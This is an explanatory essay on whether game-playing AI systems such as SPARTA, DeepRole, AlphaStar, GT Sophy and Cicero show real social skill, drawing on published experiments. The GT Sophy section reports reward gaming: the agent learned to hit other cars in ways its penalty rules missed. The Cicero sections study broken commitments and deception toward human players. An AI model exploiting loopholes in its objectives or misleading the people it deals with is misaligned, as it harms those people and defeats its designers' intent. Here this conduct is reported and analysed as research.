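SPARTA, a search method by Adam Lerer, Noam Brown and two colleagues, came close to a perfect score in that easier setting. As *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) explains, SPARTA starts from a fixed policy that all the players know. Before each move, it simulates the rest of the game after each available action, assuming everyone follows the fixed policy, and takes the action with the best result. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports that SPARTA averaged 24.61 out of 25 over 2,000 two-player games, with perfect scores in 75% of them, while the fixed policy alone averaged 24.23. SPARTA predicts its partner so well because the partner uses the same policy.

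Some hand-written programs show even more clearly that a high score requires little understanding of others. HatBot, one of the programs that Bard and colleagues tested, plays five-player Hanabi with a trick from mathematical puzzles about coloured hats. Each player has four cards and can play or discard any of them, which gives eight possible recommendations. All copies of HatBot use the same rule to choose a recommendation for any hand they can see, and they number the recommendations from 0 to 7. There are also eight kinds of hint, because a player can name a colour or a rank to any of four teammates.

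Suppose the recommendations for the four teammates are 3, 0, 6 and 1. Their sum is 10, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 8, so the player gives hint number 2. The first teammate can see the other three hands and knows that their recommendations add up to 7. Only 3 added to 7 leaves a remainder of 2, so the first teammate's own recommendation must be 3. The other three work out theirs in the same way, so a single hint advises four players, regardless of what it reveals about anyone's cards.

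HatBot averaged 22.56. WTFWThat, which uses a related code, averaged 24.89 with five players and got a perfect score in 91.5% of games. In 2022 *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* listed WTFWThat with SPARTA's search added as the best player of three-, four- and five-player Hanabi, with 24.96 in the four-player game. Using these codes requires arithmetic and an agreement made in advance, but no theory of mind.

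Programs that learn by self-play develop their own codes. Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that averaged 24.17 in two-player games. Its "red" and "yellow" hints signalled its partner to play the newest card in hand, and the partner did so more than 80% of the time.

A human partner's newest card might be a white 1, which the team needs, and the oldest a red 4, which it can't use yet. The agent hints "red", which points out the red 4. Most people would assume that a hint refers to a playable card, according to *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020). The person reasons well about what a sensible partner would mean and plays the red 4, so the team loses a life and the white 1 stays in hand.

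This agent does something that resembles theory of mind. It infers from each hint which cards its partner must have seen to give it. Foerster and colleagues estimate that the agent conveyed about 40% of its information through conventions, beyond the literal meaning of its hints. Bard and colleagues find it suggestive that an agent that tracks beliefs outscored their other learning agents. But the agent can decode a hint because it has its partner's exact policy, which is also its own. A person playing with a stranger has to work out what the stranger knows without being sure how the stranger thinks.

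### When the partners trained separately

Bard and colleagues paired ten agents that had learned two-player Hanabi by the same method in separate training runs. Each agent scored 20 or more with a copy of itself. Scores fell sharply in mixed pairs, and some agents scored almost zero with every partner except their own copy. One agent's colour hints meant that the partner could discard its fourth card, while another used different colours to show which card to play. The drop looks especially steep because Bard and colleagues gave 0 to teams that lost all three lives.

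Hu and colleagues found a similar gap with twelve agents trained by a stronger method, which averaged 23.97 with copies and 2.52 in mixed pairs. In one pair, an agent used a hint of one colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Another version of the method also trained agents to predict which of their own cards were playable. Those agents scored about the same in self-play, 24.09, but 17.65 in mixed pairs, a difference that self-play scores alone would not have revealed.

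A good cross-play score doesn't guarantee that an agent can play with people either, because agents trained by one method may share odd habits. Hu and colleagues tested a self-play agent that scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training. When 20 members of a board game club played with it, the teams averaged 9.15 and lost all three lives in 85% of games. That average includes points from the lost games. Under the published rules, which score a lost game as zero, it could have been at most 3.75. The same club members averaged 15.75 with an agent trained by other-play, which discourages arbitrary signals, so the low scores weren't simply due to poor play by the humans.

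*Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) reports that pairs of people on one Hanabi site score 17 on average. Kantack's agent scored nearly as high, 16.5, with 21 people it had never played with. It chose moves by weighing twelve features of the game, such as whether a hint had singled out a card, and learned the weights by playing with a program that imitated Kantack. Its score shows that an agent with suitable conventions can work well with strangers without much general social competence.

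### Overcooked with human partners

Hanabi restricts communication so severely that players are almost bound to develop codes. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested self-play in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which both players can see everything. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points, as many times as they can in 400 time steps. In one of the five kitchens, the cooks keep bumping into each other, and in another, neither can make and serve a soup alone.

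Carroll and colleagues expected self-play to fail here because a partner's mistakes, unlike a poker opponent's, lower the program's score. A program that plans for the best possible partner can score badly when a real partner makes a mistake. In their example, such a program plans for 8 points and gets 1.

The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen, split them into two sets, and trained a program on each set to imitate the players. One imitator became a training partner for new agents. The other, the human proxy, stood in for a human partner when the agents were tested. Self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the proxy, and they struggled to match what an imitator scored with it. Agents that had trained with an imitator did much better with the proxy. The proxy's limitations don't explain the whole drop, because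 an agent trained with the proxy also scored far more with it than the self-play agents did.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, who each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agents trained with an imitator again outscored the self-play agents overall (p = 0.01). They scored higher in three kitchens and about the same in the other two, a smaller advantage than with the proxy. This analysis left out games in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way, and with those games included, the advantage was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

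The effect was probably weaker because people adapt. In the smallest kitchen, self-play agents kept to one route to the delivery counter even when somebody was standing in it, and people learned to keep out of the way. The imitators couldn't learn during a game. When a person adapts to an agent, the team's score goes up, and a reader of that score may credit the agent with the person's social competence.

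### Clashing conventions or unfamiliar situations

Carroll and colleagues also considered a less social explanation. Imitators of people behave more erratically than self-play agents, so an agent that trains with an imitator meets a wider range of situations, and that alone might make it do better with people. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but could not rule it out.

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found that lack of experience accounts for much of self-play agents' failure with strangers. They illustrate this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, each of which lights a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, Bob can identify the animal from whether the bulb's number is odd or even. Bob could succeed with any partner, yet self-play agents fail with strangers because they have learned to respond only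 to the bulbs that their own partner used. An agent that practised with a partner who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with everyone. No conventions clash in this game, so the failures come entirely from lack of experience.

To separate the two causes in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues exposed agents to situations that arise with other partners. They trained ten agents by self-play, paired them in every combination and saved every tenth situation that came up. The agents then trained in self-play again, starting each game from a saved situation. The team repeated this ten times, keeping the total amount of training the same as for ordinary self-play. No agent ever trained with another, so they couldn't develop conventions together.

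| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: with a copy | Ordinary self-play: with others | Saved situations: with a copy | Saved situations: with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The extra experience more than doubled the scores with unfamiliar partners in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, and nearly closed the gap in Forced Coordination. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is unsuitable for testing coordination with strangers. An agent that freezes when a partner leaves a plate in an unusual place needs more varied practice, and its low score isn't good evidence of how well it understands other people.

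But the experiment explains only part of the gap in Coordination Ring, where 71 of the original 118 points remained. Cooks there can go round the kitchen in either direction, and Carroll and colleagues had seen self-play agents collide with people who went the other way, which looks like a real clash of conventions. The saved situations also came from games with the same partners used in the test, so agents might need still more varied practice to cope with strangers.

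Later results are mixed. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports that even self-play agents trained in diverse environments develop distinct conventions, and act differently in the same situation in Counter Circuit. However, *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) found that separately trained driving agents did about as well with each other as with their own copies. Even in the same kitchen, the gap between scores with copies and scores with others varies with how the agents are trained. Gessler and colleagues found almost no gap in Cramped Room, but *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that ordinary self-play agents scored 253 there with copies of themselves and 187 with others.

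Gessler and colleagues also designed new kitchens where experience alone would not be enough. In one, only one cook can see which soup to make. That cook can press a button to show the other the recipe, which loses a few points. Self-play agents learned to signal without losing points, for example by putting an ingredient on the counter. They scored 154 with copies of themselves and −55 with others, because a wrong soup loses points. Training on saved situations raised the score with others only to −17. An agent can't learn what an ingredient on the counter means to an unfamiliar partner just by seeing more kitchens.

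### Language models and missing conventions

A general model doesn't usually learn a game by playing millions of rounds with copies of itself, so it has less opportunity to develop a private code. It can still assume a convention that its partner doesn't share. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested language models on another guessing game about a cat and a dog. Alice can see the animal, but a wall hides it from Bob. The team gains 10 points if Bob names the animal correctly and loses 10 if he doesn't. Alice can turn on a light or leave it off without losing points, or she can remove the wall, which takes 5 points off the score.

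The players score 10 if they both take "light on" to mean "cat", and −10 if they have opposite conventions. Strangers who are equally likely to have either convention would average 0, whereas removing the wall gives 10 − 5 = 5 with any sensible partner. Pairs of different models scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro used the light for "cat" even though it had written that neither meaning was better than the other, and GPT-5.2 treated "dog" as the natural reading. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the wall.

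Some models couldn't coordinate even with copies of themselves. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in about 5% of cases instead of 75%, and otherwise turned the light on for both animals, which gave Bob no information. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

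In the same study, models that chose their moves one at a time matched human scores and used the same strategies as people in a game where players can work out a hint from its ordinary meaning. A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions also made models consistently remove the wall, so they could follow the safe strategy but often didn't recognize that they needed it. Hayler and colleagues say their experiments can't determine how much the failures come from weak reasoning about a partner's beliefs and how much from not noticing that the players have no shared convention.

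## Matches that leave out the social part of the game

Bridge partners have a problem much like the one in Hanabi, because the rules let them share information about their cards only through their moves. A program called NooK outscored eight world champions at bridge in March 2022, but players in that match had no partner to exchange information with.

### Bridge without bidding

Four people play bridge in two partnerships. A hand begins with an auction, in which each bid offers to win a certain number of tricks and also, by agreement between partners, describes the bidder's cards. One member of the partnership that wins the auction becomes the declarer. The declarer's partner lays their cards face up on the table, and the declarer plays both hands. The other pair defends, and each defender has to work out what their partner holds from the cards their partner plays.

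The French start-up NukkAI set up a bridge challenge between its program NooK and human champions, with 800 deals in 80 sets of ten. According to ZME Science (2022), nobody bid. NooK and the champions each started from a predetermined contract and played against a pair of robots, which were the best available but weaker than human experts. NooK won 67 of the 80 sets.

NooK was always the declarer, the one player who doesn't have to cooperate, since the partner's cards are in plain view and the partner makes no decisions. Fortune (2022) reported Noam Brown's objections that bidding is the hardest part of bridge and that adaptable humans are much harder to play with than a fixed bot. Brogan's article is headlined *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players*, but in the text Brogan wrote more carefully that NooK had beaten the champions' "records". NooK did play a declarer's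 cards against these robots better than world champions did. That takes skill at inferring where the hidden cards are, but the result is no evidence about bidding, defending or getting on with a partner.

### Avalon with a silent player

*The Resistance: Avalon* is a hidden-role game in which a secret minority deceives the majority. In the five-player version, two players are spies, who know each other, and three belong to the Resistance. One Resistance player, Merlin, knows everybody's role. In each round, the players take turns proposing a team of two or three for a mission until a majority approves one. The team members then secretly vote for success or failure, and one vote for failure makes the mission fail. Only spies may vote for failure. The spies win if three missions fail. If three succeed, the Resistance wins unless a spy called the Assassin can then name Merlin, so Merlin has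 to help without being obvious about it. Players usually talk throughout, accusing others, defending themselves and challenging each other's claims.

*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepRole, a program that plays Avalon without producing or reading a word. DeepRole combines counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind the poker programs, with a running estimate of how likely each of the 60 possible role assignments is. After each vote or mission, it raises the probability of the assignments under which the players' actions were likely, and rules out any that are logically impossible.

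A failed mission shows how much an action can reveal about who the spies are. If two of five players are spies, there are ten possible pairs, and to an onlooker each player has a 40% chance of being a spy. When a two-person mission fails, at least one of its members must be a spy, which rules out the three pairs made up of the other players. If the remaining seven pairs are equally likely, each mission member now has a 4/7 (57%) chance of being a spy, and each of the other players has a 2/7 (29%) chance.

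DeepRole's human opponents could talk. They played on the website ProAvalon.com, where they could use the chat as they liked, and they knew which players were programs. Serrino and colleagues compared how often DeepRole and a person won when each took the fifth seat at a table. The figures in brackets are the numbers of results behind each win rate:

| Other four players | DeepRole in the fifth seat | A person in the fifth seat |
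|---|---|---|
| Four copies of DeepRole | 46.9% (7,500) | 38.8% (1,451) |
| Four people | 60.0% (80) | 48.1% (1,675) |

The advantage in the top row is much too large to be luck, but in those games one person played with four copies of DeepRole and had nobody to talk to. Only the bottom row covers games in which DeepRole played against people who could talk to each other, and there were just 80 of them. Spies win more often, and DeepRole was a spy in 43 of those games (54%), compared with the 40% expected under the rules. Reweighting the two roles to match the rules reduces its advantage from 11.9 points to 9.7, with a standard error of about 5.8, so the advantage is no longer statistically significant. Serrino and colleagues' conclusion that DeepRole outperforms people "as both a cooperator and a competitor" is therefore well supported only for games in which the human player had nobody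 to talk to.

Still, DeepRole, at least, was competitive in games where people were talking. Perhaps moves and votes alone carry enough information to win, in which case its silence wasn't much of a handicap. Some evidence supports this. When Serrino and colleagues had DeepRole watch games between people, its estimates of who the spies were became more accurate as the games went on. In one game that a player later published with a commentary, DeepRole was the Assassin and correctly identified the human Merlin, who had kept proposing teams without spies.

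This reading is plausible, but it counts against Avalon as a test more than it counts in DeepRole's favour. If a player can win from the voting record, then winning is weak evidence that the player can persuade people or see through their lies. The reading also doesn't show that conversation is worthless to people. Comparing games between people with and without the chat could measure that, but Serrino and colleagues do not report such a comparison. Silence probably also disadvantaged DeepRole less than it would a person, because everyone knew that it couldn't talk and had no reason to find this suspicious. DeepRole has shown that it can infer hidden loyalties from behaviour, which is part of theory of mind.

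### Diplomacy without messages

In ordinary Diplomacy, players negotiate in private before each turn and then reveal their orders simultaneously. In the no-press variant, they can't send messages. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) presents an agent that played people on the website webDiplomacy, and two volunteers also took part in experiments on whether humans could exploit it. Players without messages can still cooperate a little, by supporting another player's attack and waiting to see whether the favour is returned, but they can't make promises, explain a change of plan or lie.

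Both sides had to play in silence here, unlike in DeepRole's games, so people lost whatever advantage they have in negotiation. The paper's title includes this restriction, and the claim to human-level play is sound as long as "no-press" is repeated with it. The result also matters for programs that do send messages, such as Cicero, because a program that already plays this well in silence may not need its messages to win.

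### Speed and sight in StarCraft II

A match can also keep the whole game but give the machine an advantage unrelated to understanding other players. In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Each sees only what their own units can see, so good players scout, try to mislead their opponent and guess at the opponent's plans. In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each.

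Irpan (2019) thought some of the criticism of AlphaStar was fair and reduced it to two points, how much of the map it could see and how fast it could act. Human players see the map through a camera that shows one part at a time, while AlphaStar received data at once on everything its units could see. Vinyals, one of its developers, said they had relaxed this limit mostly for computational reasons.

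DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January post that announced the wins, credits them to better decisions rather than speed. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds on average to react. Five days later, DeepMind added that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

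Bursts of speed matter because a few seconds of combat can decide a game. Korzekwa (2019) reviewed the recordings for *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. In one game, MaNa's peak came from switching between groups of units early on without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar's came in battle. Korzekwa then looked at five-second peaks in 15 games between professionals. They often reached 550 to 600 actions per minute outside combat, but typically 200 to 350 in combat, where he couldn't confidently credit anyone with more than 450. One professional won with a combat peak of 215. In the games AlphaStar won against MaNa, its lowest peak was just under 500, with no wasted clicks.

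Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed. He warned that the comparison was harder than many critics thought, because he isn't an expert player and had to judge by eye which bursts counted as combat.

A former semi-professional, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thought the complaint misguided. The player argued that people can press keys fast enough but are limited by the time they need to work out the right order, so StarCraft rewards fast thinking. That may well be right about StarCraft, but if so, a win mostly shows fast thinking about units, and anyone who wanted to show that AlphaStar could outwit people would need other evidence. Another commenter complained that later versions rarely scouted and couldn't react properly to what the opponent was doing.

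On the day of the announcement, MaNa beat a version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* attributed the loss to the removal of one of AlphaStar's superhuman advantages. But this was a single game, and there are other explanations. The new version had trained for only seven days, and MaNa found a glaring flaw in how it managed its units. Having to move a camera also made little difference in DeepMind's internal ratings.

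DeepMind then agreed stricter limits with professional players and Blizzard, the game's publisher. The next version had to use a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, including camera movements. One action can count as up to three in the game's own statistics, so the cap allows up to 792 actions per minute by that measure. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that AlphaStar's peak action rates were well below those of humans in practice. AlphaStar played anonymously online and ranked above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server.

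TLO called the new version "very fair" in DeepMind's second post, *AlphaStar* (October 2019). He had helped set the limits and is an author of the paper, so he was not an independent judge. MaNa, who isn't an author, also approved of the limits, but said he could still spot some of AlphaStar's weaknesses. The evidence supports the claim that AlphaStar played better than almost everyone at roughly human speed. It doesn't show that this version would have beaten MaNa. AlphaStar's opponents also had little chance to study it, because they didn't know who they were playing.

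OpenAI Five had more help than AlphaStar. Its game, Dota 2, is closer to a social game than StarCraft because the five players on each side have to work together. Vinyals and colleagues, who were presenting a rival program, report that OpenAI simplified the rules, limited the choice of characters, hand-coded some decisions and did not restrict the camera. OpenAI also trained its five players together, so none of them had to cooperate with a stranger. One commenter on Korzekwa's article found the program's mechanical advantage even more blatant than AlphaStar's, but offered no measurements. An earlier version still lost to professionals at a cut-down game in 2018, so these advantages weren't enough by themselves. The later wins show that OpenAI Five played a reduced form of Dota 2 very well as a team that had trained together.

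### Teaching a racing program manners

Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy), Sony AI's agent for the realistic racing game Gran Turismo Sport, had to satisfy human judges as well as win. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, say that a racer needs car control, tactics, etiquette and strategy. In professional races, judges called stewards penalise drivers for improper collisions. The rules are ambiguous, and the stewards consider the context, such as how the contact affected the other car.

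GT Sophy learned by trial and error to maximise a reward, a number its developers assigned to each moment of driving. For driving alone, they rewarded progress along the track and subtracted points for leaving it, hitting a wall or losing grip. Within a day or two, GT Sophy was faster than 95% of the people whose lap times were in a large dataset, and after more than a week of further training it could beat top drivers on all three test tracks. Nothing in this reward concerned other drivers, so a program can set excellent lap times without learning to drive considerately around others.

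Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how the developers taught sportsmanship to GT Sophy, a racing program. They began by penalising every collision, whoever caused it, and GT Sophy drove too cautiously. With a very large penalty, it pulled over and waited for the other cars to pass before driving on alone. Next they tried to penalise only the collisions that GT Sophy caused. They had too few labelled examples to train a program to assign blame, so they wrote rules by hand, but each time GT Sophy learned to hit other cars in ways the rules didn't penalise. Just over a week before its first public race, it was shoving test drivers out of the way, and the feedback was that stewards would disqualify it.

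The final penalty added up three parts:

penalty = *a*·*C* + *b*·*R*·*d*² + *c*·*U*

*C* is 1 if there was any contact with another car, *R* is 1 if GT Sophy ran into a car from behind, and *U* is 1 if the contact looked unsporting, such as sideswiping a car on a straight. Each is otherwise 0. *d* is the difference between the two cars' velocities. The developers set the weights *a*, *b* and *c* by hand, and used the last term only on the fastest track, the Circuit de la Sarthe. The small penalty for any contact closed the loopholes, and the other two penalties punished clear offences without making GT Sophy drive too cautiously.

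The training opponents also affected how GT Sophy drove around other cars. Copies of GT Sophy brake at the same moment, so an agent trained against them may hit a person who brakes a fraction of a second earlier. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions, and agents that trained against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars and lost. The developers therefore picked a mixture of well-behaved opponents. A committee then compared versions of GT Sophy, and test drivers at the game's studio, Polyphony Digital, gave their opinions before the final choice.

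Four copies of GT Sophy lost to four of the world's best players by 86 points to 70 in July 2021, then won the rematch in October by 104 to 52. These results support the claim that GT Sophy could outrace top players while behaving well enough to satisfy the stewards. That good behavior came largely from people, who wrote the penalties, chose the opponents and selected the version that raced. When Wurman and colleagues removed parts of the collision penalty, GT Sophy became much more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged it far too unsportsmanlike.

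"Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning" acknowledges that its racing system, GT Sophy, lacked "strategic savvy", which it says involves thinking about opponents. For example, GT Sophy would try to overtake a driver who was about to serve a penalty, where a person might wait for that driver to slow down.

### How far the remedies go

Playing by the full rules would have fixed the problem with the bridge match. But full rules only allow social skills without requiring them, and DeepRole did well in games where players could chat, even though it never read the chat. To learn whether conversation contributed to a win, a designer has to run the same program with and without conversation.

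Matching the machine's interface to a person's is difficult. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" for such matches. AlphaStar's camera restricted what it saw, but it still received lists of units instead of a picture and never had to move a mouse. One reader of Korzekwa's article suggested giving it screen images and a simulated arm. The former semi-professional had already argued that critics could always object to the next difference, such as how much of the screen a human eye takes in.

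A limit on a program's average speed still allows short bursts of faster play, so speed limits have to cover bursts too. They don't restrict precision. Researchers learn more by varying a limit than by having a professional player approve a single setting. Wurman and colleagues retrained GT Sophy with delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds, instead of its normal 23 to 30, and it still set superhuman lap times on the track they tested. Quick reactions therefore don't explain its pace there, although the test didn't include races against people. Vinyals and colleagues found that tightening AlphaStar's action limit made it much weaker against other programs. Loosening the limit also made it weaker, possibly because it then spent its training on fine control of units instead of on varied strategies.

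Scoring conduct works best when it is kept separate from the result. A penalty in Gran Turismo slows the car temporarily, so a fast enough driver can still win after receiving one. In the October race on the Circuit de la Sarthe, GT Sophy's team received two penalties for excessive contact and still finished first and second, while the human team received one penalty and two warnings. GT Sophy's team won by 50 points to 28, although the two teams' conduct was similar.

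## Diplomacy: did Cicero win by talking?

Cicero sends its human opponents private messages in ordinary English, proposes plans, answers their proposals and usually finishes ahead of them. It might win because it negotiates well, or because it chooses better moves than they do.

### Why players have to talk

Diplomacy's board is a map of Europe just before the First World War. Seven players each control one power and move armies and fleets between 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres. Each centre supports one unit, so a player who captures centres can build a larger force. A player who holds 18 centres wins outright. A game year has two movement turns, in spring and autumn, and a winter turn for adding or disbanding units.

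Before each movement turn, the players talk privately in pairs. They then submit their orders simultaneously. A unit can hold its place, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, and a fleet at sea can also carry an army across. Luck plays no part. According to Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025), an account of a tournament between language models, a unit has a strength of 1, each valid support adds 1, and the stronger side wins.

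An Austrian army in Serbia that attacks a Turkish army in Bulgaria fails without support, because one against one is a standoff. If a Russian army in Rumania supports the attack, Austria has two against one and takes Bulgaria. Russia gains nothing directly, so Austria has to offer something in return, perhaps help next year. Neither promise is binding. Russia can agree to support the attack and then order something else, and Austria will find out only when everyone's orders are revealed.

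### How Cicero plans and writes

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes Cicero, a system that Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues built at Meta by combining a planning program with a language model. They trained it on 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy. Of these, 40,408 included messages, almost 13 million in total.

Cicero starts by predicting what the other players will do. One of its models, trained to imitate human players, estimates each player's likely orders from the board and the conversation so far. On its own, this model is easily misled by false messages. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in the supplement to the same paper, give an example in which the model, playing England, is 94% likely to send an army to Norway. Russia then thanks England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England never agreed to anything, and the probability that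 the model sends it to Belgium rises to 85%. In human games, thanks like this usually follow a real agreement, so the model predicts orders as if there had been one.

Cicero corrects for this with a planning method called piKL. It assumes that each player wants a good result but won't stray far from what people usually do. At each step of the calculation, the probability of an action *a* is proportional to

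τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ)

where τ(*a*) is the imitation model's probability, *Q*(*a*) is the action's expected value to the player, and λ sets how closely the prediction follows human habit. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the imitation model gives England an 80% chance of keeping a truce and a 20% chance of breaking it, and that breaking it is worth 0.1 more. With λ at 1, the predicted chance of a betrayal is 22%. It rises to 40% with λ at 0.1 and to 97% with λ at 0.02.

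Cicero uses a smaller λ for its own moves than for its predictions of other players, so a conversation affects those predictions more than it affects Cicero's own moves. The expected values come from a model that Bakhtin and colleagues trained by self-play. They penalized departures from human play to avoid the private conventions that make self-play agents bad partners in Hanabi. The model does not take messages as input.

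Cicero writes messages only after this planning. The planner gives the language model an "intent", which consists of the orders Cicero plans to play and the orders it will try to get the recipient to play. For the recipient, the planner picks the orders that are best for Cicero among those the recipient is reasonably likely to play. If the intent has Cicero moving into Bulgaria with Austria's support, for example, the language model might generate a message to Austria requesting that support. Cicero recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message.

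Several filters then check each draft. Sixteen classifiers detect nonsense, and in live games they rejected about 53% of drafts. Another filter removes messages that contradict the intent, and another removes those that would lower Cicero's expected result, such as a message telling a neighbour about a coming attack.

This is closer to theory of mind than anything in the poker programs, since Cicero predicts what particular people will do from what they have said. But Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero models conversation only in terms of the current turn's actions. It doesn't model how a message might affect a relationship later in the game.

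### The league result

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. It played anonymously against 82 opponents, who did not know that one of the players was a program. The games ended after the game year 1908. If nobody had won outright, each player's score was the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of all players' squares. With final totals of 10, 8, 6, 5, 5, 0 and 0, for example, the leader scores 100/250, or 40%.

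Cicero's average score was 25.8%, and its opponents averaged 12.4%. Seven equal players would each average 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, came second among the 19 who had played at least five games, and won an eight-game tournament within the league. No player sent a message during the games suggesting they thought they were playing a program.

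The result shows that Cicero could compete in the full game against people who thought it was human, but not how much its messages helped. To partly answer that, Brown and colleagues compared Cicero's final orders with the orders it would have given before any conversation that turn. They counted how often one player supported another's move and the other player made that move. Conversation helped Cicero coordinate, raising the count from 2.1 per game to 2.6, but it still coordinated less well than the human players, who reached 3.5.

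### Taking the messages away

If Cicero wins through tactics, it should still do well when it can't talk. Brown and colleagues tested this in simulation, with one Cicero against six programs that imitated human play and human messages. They ran 280 games for each version of Cicero:

| Version of Cicero | Average score |
|---|---|
| Normal | 32.0% |
| Sends no messages | 13.7% |
| Sends no messages and ignores those it receives | 10.8% |
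| Writes without intents or filters | 35.5% |
| Sends about four times as many messages | 50.4% |

Cicero scored less than half as much when it sent no messages. Removing the intents and filters, which exist to make the messages sensible, did not lower its score, which depended instead on how many messages it sent. Brown and colleagues explain that in human games, players who exchange many friendly messages tend to treat each other well. The imitators Cicero played against had learned this correlation, so almost any chatter made them friendlier. Cicero's gain from talking was therefore largely due to this weakness in its opponents.

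Cicero itself was harder to influence with messages. Against six normal copies, a Cicero that sent four times as many messages scored 15.7%, barely above an equal share of 14.3%. A Cicero that neither sent nor read messages scored 10.5%, so communication still helped.

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran a similar test in which seven copies of Cicero played 180 games against each other. In each game, three copies could send messages and four played in silence. The three talkers wrote freely in 60 games. In another 60, only their messages about game actions got through, and in the remaining 60 they sent random messages from old human games. The researchers then estimated how the type of message and the power a copy played affected its final number of supply centres.

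Compared with random messages, the best form of communication, messages about actions only, added 0.2 supply centres (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 (2.0 to 3.6). Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that tactics drive Cicero's performance. However, the comparison with random messages measures the value of sensible content, not the effect of complete silence. The listeners were also copies of Cicero, which rarely change their plans because of what they are told, so the test can't show that talk is useless against people, who may be easier to persuade.

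### Twenty-four games with people

For their games with people, Wongkamjan and colleagues recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 a game. Two to four people took part in each game, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. The people knew they were playing with a program, and during the game they guessed which players were programs. They also marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as true or false.

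To measure persuasion, the researchers needed to know what players had meant to do before anybody talked to them. They asked the human players to enter their planned orders before each negotiation, and took Cicero's from its planner. A parser, a program that turns sentences into structured descriptions, then picked out the moves that players mentioned in their messages. With those three records they defined two measures:

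- **Persuasion:** one player suggests an action to another, who had not planned it before the negotiation but includes it in their final orders.
- **Broken commitment:** a player says they will do something, or agrees to do it, and leaves it out of their final orders.

| Sender and recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages that broke a commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
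| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

Despite its winning record, Cicero persuaded people only about half as often as other people did. It broke fewer commitments than people did, yet they suspected 14.4% of its messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. People were poor at detecting lies, correctly identifying only five in the 2,276 messages they sent each other.

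People also lied to Cicero more than to each other. They marked 273 of their messages to Cicero (about 5.3%) and 45 of their messages to other people (about 2.0%) as deliberate lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues give these counts as 3.7% and 0.6% of all the messages people sent, which exaggerates the contrast because people wrote to Cicero more than twice as often as to each other.

### How much the comparison can bear

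Cicero's 20 wins in 24 games overstate its advantage, because copies of it held 99 of the 168 seats. If all the players had been equally good, a copy of Cicero would have won about 14 games. Each Cicero seat won about one game in five, compared with one in seven for equal players. If every seat had had the same chance, the probability of 20 or more Cicero wins would have been about 1%, so Cicero probably was the stronger player.

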